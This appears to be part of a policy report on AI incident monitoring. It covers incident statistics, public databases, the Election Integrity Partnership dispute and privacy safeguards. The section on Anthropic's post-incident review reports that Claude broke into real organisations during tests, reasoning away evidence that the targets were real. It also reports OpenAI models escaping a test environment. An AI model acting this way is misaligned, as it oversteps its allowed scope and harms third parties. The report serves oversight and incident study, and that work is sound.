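Abraham and colleagues made the only attempt to measure the effect of responses to AI incidents. They studied deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, and adjusted the number of recorded incidents for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. The adjusted number fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020. Broader policies introduced later, such as the EU AI Act, had no effect or coincided with a rise. The researchers conclude that action works when a platform can control distribution. That is plausible, but there were hardly any recorded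 incidents before 2023, so the apparent success in 2020 rests on very few cases.

AI companies could produce stronger evidence because they decide who receives which response. For minor violations, a company could warn a random half of the accounts and compare how many in each half break the rules again within a month. If 20 per cent of the warned users and 30 per cent of the others did, the warning would have prevented about a third of repeat violations. The people who judge the later conversations shouldn't know who received a warning. No company should run such a trial when someone may be in danger.

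Testing a new monitor this way is harder, because it will find more incidents wherever the company switches it on. The company would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as reports from victims.

### Why incident counts do not measure risk

Counting incidents over time looks like an easier way to tell whether AI is becoming safer. But the number in any record depends on three things:

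recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that somebody records

A rise could mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that journalists have become more interested.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these for conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated how many of these conversations took place and in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them:

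| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

The estimates suggest that total harm rose much less than the sixfold increase in database entries would imply, and that harm per conversation fell, although more people were affected. The absolute numbers are very uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured harmful responses on particularly challenging conversations. Their model gives a probability of only 59 per cent that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

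California requires companies to report self-driving car collisions and miles driven, which allows a direct check on what the AI Incident Database misses. Abraham and colleagues compared 85 months of these reports with the database. In 46 of those months, the database contained no self-driving car incidents, although companies had reported at least one collision every month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match.

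The phases that the researchers inferred from the two records, such as "rapid expansion", matched in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The gap between the two records is partly due to their different thresholds, since the official record includes minor collisions that newspapers rarely report.

Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell, which they took to mean that more driving, rather than greater danger, explained the count. The fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that safety improved. The case for needing mileage data is much stronger, because without it nobody could check whether more driving explained the count.

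### What public databases contain

In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database relies on people to submit material, mostly news articles, and on human editors to decide what counts, while the OECD's monitor uses language models to classify groups of related articles from a news service.

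Each method distorts the count. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven enthusiasts had submitted more than 70 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, which mostly involved American companies' systems. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may be counted as a separate incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends. For the self-harm question, a search of the monitor produced 77 matches in 2025, of which three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles.

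An incident has to pass six filters before it appears in either database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, the database would contain only 1.6 per cent of all incidents.

Some AI incidents are far more likely to be reported than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can reach the news within hours, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be reported, even if it harms thousands.

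The companies involved contribute little to the public record. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 distinct incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of these, or 1.7 per cent. They only have to disclose what matters to investors, so the omissions don't necessarily break the rules. With so few company reports, the databases depend on journalists for almost everything. Applying the capture-recapture formula to two of them would therefore give too low a total, because an incident that no journalist covered will be missing from both.

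These databases are still useful as collections of examples. A team can search them for kinds of failure it hasn't prepared for and turn some of those into planted tests.

### What a post-incident review should contain

A count can't explain why a team missed something. For that, somebody has to reconstruct a single case in detail. Anthropic published such a review on 30 July 2026, about tests in which Claude had to break into fictional companies' systems. The test machines had internet access by mistake, and Claude broke into three real organisations. Anthropic had to correct or extend parts of the review over the next six weeks:

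| Part of the review | What Anthropic published in July | What it added later |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Earliest incident in April. Search began and tests stopped on 23 July. All three incidents found by 24 July. Notices sent on 27 July. | A fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August |
| Search | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access | The AI agent that did the search had missed a set of transcripts |
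| Causes | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left internet access open, while Claude's instructions said it had none | Two faults in the models: reasoning away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task |
| Why nobody noticed | Too few checks before the tests, no live monitoring and too little review of transcripts | Automated reviews had generally covered only a sample of transcripts |
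| People affected | Three organisations. The two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. | Notice to everyone affected, including in the fourth case |
| Changes | More monitoring, better investigation tools and closer checks on partners | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, and written rules for testing partners |

The July review follows what engineers call a blameless approach. It looks for weaknesses in the process instead of a person to punish, which makes people more likely to describe their mistakes honestly. Anthropic also planned its fixes as if it were solely responsible, although a partner had shared in the misunderstanding. That is sensible, because a company that blames a partner may leave its own weaknesses in place.

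The review was less clear about the limits of its search. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. The January case showed why these questions mattered. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A review should state what the team searched, how, and how well that method finds known cases. Hiding a few known cases in the 141,006 runs might have exposed the weakness of the first search.

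Anthropic also revised its explanation of what caused the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. By 31 August, it was blaming both. The first explanation was not unreasonable after a week's work, but a team that closes its review at that point may fix only one of the causes. Teams should set a date for revisiting their conclusions.

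Good reviews lead to changes that someone can check. Anthropic now asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the environment can lead a model to mistake a real system for part of the exercise. It also wants the model to try to break out of the test environment, under close supervision, before the real tests begin. A promise of "more monitoring" is harder to check unless it includes a target, such as detecting nine out of ten planted cases within an hour.

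The timeline suggests that detection has the most room for improvement. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after it had identified the incidents, but the earliest of the three had gone unnoticed since April and the fourth for about seven months. The evidence of these incidents was already in the company's records, and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found the false Philadelphia murder tip in its own test logs.

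Anthropic began its July search because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents, since the organisations it had reached hadn't noticed them. Other companies can use a published review in the same way if it describes the failure precisely enough for them to search their logs for it.

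## Keeping monitoring legitimate: privacy, neutrality and political attack

A monitoring team that finds incidents quickly and checks them well can still lose its ability to work if enough people think it has no right to watch. The Election Integrity Partnership ran into this problem. By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of its four members, faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries and had lost most of its staff, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024).

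### The critics' case

The Partnership let outside organizations file tickets, including some that were part of the government or worked closely with it. The Center for Internet Security, which forwarded reports from state and local election officials, filed 101 of the 639 in-scope tickets. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda, and the Democratic National Committee (DNC) also filed tickets.

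The First Amendment stops the US government from suppressing lawful speech, and a false claim about an election is usually lawful. Officials therefore usually can't order a platform to remove such a post, and critics object when they instead pass it to researchers who recommend its removal. The Republican chairmen quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Green, Bishop Uncover New Evidence of DHS, Big Tech Collaborating* (2023) call this "censorship laundering". Their committee obtained Stanford's ticket records and found that government employees, sometimes using their government email addresses, had helped to flag posts.

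RealClearInvestigations obtained data on nearly 400 of the tickets. Its reporter is also a senior contributor to The Federalist, an outlet that one ticket flagged, but the extracts are informative whoever chose them:

- An employee of the Global Engagement Center found a video of a poll worker supposedly altering ballots. The employee called it "outside of my lane due to Privacy Act restrictions" and left it to the Partnership and Instagram.
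- An elected official reported a tweet about voting machines because it "vastly overstates" the problem, while conceding that old machines did have issues. Twitter took the tweet down.
- The New York Post reported that people had cast ballots in the names of two dead New Yorkers. One analyst thought the story "very likely true" but no evidence of widespread fraud, and recommended that platforms label links to it.

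The third case is awkward for any monitor, because a reader who sees a warning on a true story may conclude that whoever put it there has taken a side. Such cases were common, with 49 per cent of the Partnership's tickets involving an exaggerated issue. Fewer than 1 per cent involved foreign interference, so the work was overwhelmingly about what Americans said to one another.

The tickets also overwhelmingly concerned speakers on the right, according to RealClearInvestigations, with a few exceptions such as a tweet by Daniel Goldman, later a Democratic congressman, about undelivered ballots. The House Committee on Homeland Security said that selection depended on "what an individual happened to stumble across".

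### The researchers' reply

In its public statement, the Election Integrity Partnership stressed that the platforms made their own decisions. They took no visible action on about two thirds of the links it flagged. When a ticket flagged a tweet by President Trump, Twitter concluded that the tweet had broken no rule. The Partnership's own analysts found 79 per cent of the incidents, and its leaders decided whether outside reports were in scope.

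The statement also denies that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, sent the Partnership any examples of misinformation, or that the Partnership reported posts to companies on CISA's behalf. CISA could still have been part of the reporting channel without filing tickets itself. The Election Integrity Partnership acknowledged in its final report that a CISA task force helped election officials with their reports to platforms, and some tickets record replies from Twitter and Facebook that came back through CISA.

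On partisanship, the researchers point out that they invited both national party committees to send reports. They contacted the Republican committee on 28 July 2020 and got no answer. The DNC sent four reports, only two of which led to a referral to a platform. The Partnership also asked the DNC to help correct a graphic that Democratic affiliates had shared, which gave the wrong postal-voting deadlines.

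One referral helped a group on the right. The civil-rights organisation NAACP passed on threatening emails supposedly sent by the Proud Boys, a far-right group, on Trump's behalf. A related video seemed to show Proud Boys hackers forging postal ballots. Analysts found that the computer under attack was a virtual machine hosted in Moldova and sent their findings to CISA, which forwarded them to the FBI. The Trump administration soon announced that Iran was behind the campaign. The critics object to this kind of close contact with CISA, but here it helped to expose a foreign operation.

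The Partnership explains the lean in its tickets by saying that most false claims about the 2020 vote spread through right-wing influencers. That may well be true, but biased selection would produce the same lean. Tickets about left-leaning accounts alone were as likely to contain a link to a fact-check as tickets about right-leaning accounts alone, which suggests that analysts treated both sides similarly once a ticket existed. This is only a partial check, because it doesn't show whether analysts overlooked posts on the left.

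A random sample of election posts could show whether the tickets leaned right because of what people were posting or because of how posts were selected. Reviewers with different politics would judge a few hundred posts without seeing who wrote them. If 80 per cent of the rule-breaking posts in the sample came from the right, and 80 per cent of the tickets were about posts from the right, the lean would reflect what people were posting. If only 60 per cent of the rule-breaking posts in the sample came from the right, selection would have added to the lean. The Partnership never had such a sample, so neither side can prove its point from the tickets.

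### What the courts did and did not decide

Two states and five social-media users sued federal officials, claiming that government pressure had led platforms to censor them. Lower courts ordered several agencies to limit their contacts with the platforms. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

The Court decided the case on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would prevent. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often used their own judgement. The majority also thought that many of the trial judge's factual findings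 were clearly wrong.

The Court did not decide whether officials had broken the First Amendment. The three dissenting justices called the government's conduct a successful campaign of coercion and warned that the ruling left it as "an attractive model for future officials" (quoted by the Standing for Freedom Center, an advocacy group). The decision also didn't settle whether the Partnership's work was lawful, because the plaintiffs were suing the government. NPR (2024) reported that the Stanford researchers were no longer part of the case by then.

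The plaintiffs and the Trump administration settled in March 2026. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) sets out the terms. The Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not use threats to make five named platforms suppress the plaintiffs' lawful posts, but they may still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful.

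The parties to the Missouri v. Biden settlement agreed that nobody should read it as evidence or as an admission, and the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Consent Decree* attributes the description of a coordinated censorship operation to the plaintiffs. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) incorrectly announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans.

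Renée DiResta, who was the Observatory's research manager and so has a stake in the dispute, argues that after the change of administration the government wanted to lose the case. The Standing for Freedom Center says instead that the government settled just as it faced deadlines to submit arguments and open its files. No court has ruled on the central accusation.

A separate lawsuit did target the researchers. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, filed it in May 2023 for the activist Jill Hines and for Jim Hoft, founder of The Gateway Pundit, one of the two sites that spread the most misinformation in the Partnership's data. America First Legal celebrated an early ruling that let the suit go ahead (*VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory*), but the same court dismissed the suit after more than three years (Techdirt, *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation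 Researchers Dismissed*).

The dismissal came too late to restore what the Observatory had lost. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023, and DiResta left in June 2024 when Stanford did not renew her contract. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person team would stop researching elections. Stanford denied that it was closing the Observatory and said the work would continue, according to The College Fix's *Stanford insists Internet Observatory which engaged in election time censorship*. Stamos and DiResta called the attacks politically motivated but thanked the university for defending their work in court.

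In its final report, the Partnership advised future projects to consider more formal arrangements than its own. A monitor that expects controversy should agree beforehand who will pay for lawyers and who will answer requests for records. It should also write its tickets assuming that a hostile reader will see them.

### What remained by the 2026 midterms

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public carried on, with about 20 researchers working on election rumours in 2024, according to GeekWire. It published its rapid analyses in a newsletter and on its website. Publishing openly avoids much of the argument over private referrals, but a platform or election official then has to notice the analysis and decide to act.

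Researchers have also lost tools. In 2020 the Partnership's analysts relied on lists on Twitter and in CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following public posts. Twitter ended free access for outside software in 2023, and Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Meta offers approved researchers a replacement, but a team that forms 100 days before a vote may not get approval in time.

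Government support for monitoring shrank too. The federal government stopped funding the Center for Internet Security's information-sharing centre for elections in early 2025, and the State Department closed the successor to the Global Engagement Center that April. In 2024, CISA ran a war room that exchanged information with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report, published on the eve of the November 2026 midterms, that expected the agency to be "largely absent". Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) says CNN described the channels for warning election officials of foreign threats as the weakest since 2016.

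CISA had offered some renewed help by September. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Arizona planned to accept it, but other officials said it had come too late and that staff cuts had already weakened their relationships with the agency. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that AI was making deceptive messages cheaper for foreign operatives to produce. All these articles appeared before the vote, so they describe lost capacity but can't show its consequences.

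### Who consented in the WhatsApp groups

The Partnership's critics complained about the monitoring of public posts. Ghana's 2016 centre also followed 35 closed WhatsApp groups, after asking their administrators.

A group's administrator can let a monitoring team in but can't consent to monitoring on behalf of the other members. They may have joined to talk to neighbours or fellow party supporters, and some may not have noticed that the team was there. The centre had a representative at the national security task force, so a remark meant for friends could have reached the police.

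The centre collected about 50 other WhatsApp messages for every one that was useful to a responder. People had deliberately sent some of these to the centre, and others came from the groups. Researchers later read all the messages for a study, which group members who accepted monitoring on polling day had not necessarily agreed to.

A centre could do better with little effort. It could post a notice in each group to tell members who is reading and who might receive a report, and let them object. It could pass on the place and the problem without the sender's name or number, and delete irrelevant messages after reviewing them. The notice would also warn anyone planning violence, so the centre would probably learn less. That may be acceptable for a centre that mainly wants to hear about missing ballot papers.

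### When the monitor owns the product

People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes, often in more detail than they would put in a group chat. They accept terms of service that allow some monitoring, but few read them. An employer that buys a chatbot accepts the terms for its staff, much as the WhatsApp administrators did for their groups.

For years the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, graded internet companies on whether they demanded a warrant before giving the government a user's messages, told the user about the request, and published figures on such requests. A company that reports a user to the police on its own initiative bypasses the warrant. This may be justified when someone's life is in danger, but the lower the threshold for reporting, the more the company does what the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to do.

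Monitoring can also do harm when nobody reports anything. Someone who fears that a reviewer will read their conversation may not ask a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or an abusive partner, and the logs won't show that they held back.

AI companies could draw a rule from the employee who cited the Privacy Act. If an agency may not collect certain information itself, a company shouldn't search its users' conversations for it as a favour. Legal orders should go through lawyers, and the company should label any government tip in the monitoring queue with its source.

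The official who reported the tweet about voting machines had a conflict of interest, and an AI company has a larger one. It decides whether a complaint about its own product describes a fault, how serious the fault is and whether to tell anyone. The company looks vigilant when people hear that it has banned criminals, but it may lose customers when they hear that its product gave wrong medical answers. Companies' public reports therefore probably include too much about misuse by outsiders and too little about faults in their products.

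### Safeguards and their limits

No single safeguard deals with both privacy and self-interest. The comparison below is mostly inference from the cases in the earlier sections.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Reviewers who invent offences after the fact | Vague wording, which the company can change |
| Aggregate analysis | Staff reading individual conversations | Rare but serious cases |
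| Retention limits | Leaks and new uses of old conversations | Incidents that come to light late |
| Appeals | Lasting harm from a mistaken ban | People who never learn that someone flagged them |
| Outside audit | A company marking its own work | Records that the company doesn't show the auditor |
| Transparency reports | Unnoticed growth in bans or police referrals | Whether each decision was right |
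| Whistleblower protection | Managers who bury a finding | Staff who don't know what their colleagues found |

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, an aggregate analysis system in which a language model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and leaves out identifying details. The system drops groups that are too small and shows staff the rest. This works well for finding common faults, but if the minimum were 50 users, staff would never see a lone spy using the model to break into networks. A company therefore still needs monitors that can single out one account, though it can at least limit human reading to flagged conversations.

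In 2025 Anthropic's consumer policy let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. Long retention helps when an incident is discovered late. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so deleting the log after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. But that log came from the company's own test and contained no customer's private information. A company can keep test logs for years and delete ordinary conversations much sooner.

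Users also can't rely completely on a deletion date, because only data that a company never stores is safe from a court order to preserve it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order to preserve new chats ended that September.

**Notice and appeal.** The Partnership flagged a tweet about destroyed ballot envelopes by the lawyer Ron Coleman, who corrected it himself within hours. He asked RealClearInvestigations why nobody had confronted him instead of reporting him. His question is fair when the speaker is honest and the matter can wait. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but users have nothing to appeal if a reviewer read their conversation and took no action. A company could tell these users afterwards that their conversation was read, unless the notice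 would help an attacker or put somebody at risk.

**Outside audit.** Preparing for an outside audit can uncover problems before the auditor reads anything, as when Anthropic found its January security incident while gathering material for METR. But users lose some privacy if the auditor reads their conversations. A company can limit that loss by letting auditors plant test cases, confirm that the monitors cover all traffic, and read a small sample of conversations with names removed.

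**Transparency reports.** A count of bans or referrals is hard to interpret on its own. The Partnership's figures were more useful because they separated tickets its analysts opened from those that came from outside. Critics and defenders could also argue from the same numbers. An AI company could publish how many cases came from its own monitors, from users, from other companies and from governments, and what share of each led to action. It should also publish how many bans it reversed on appeal.

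Reviewers may disagree with their managers about whether to refer a user to the police, as British Columbia alleges they did at OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, and they need somewhere else to take the case. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover certain employees of frontier developers who report violations of that law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. One user's threats would probably fall far short of that standard. A company could let any reviewer send a disputed case to someone outside the product's chain of command, and record who made the final decision and why.
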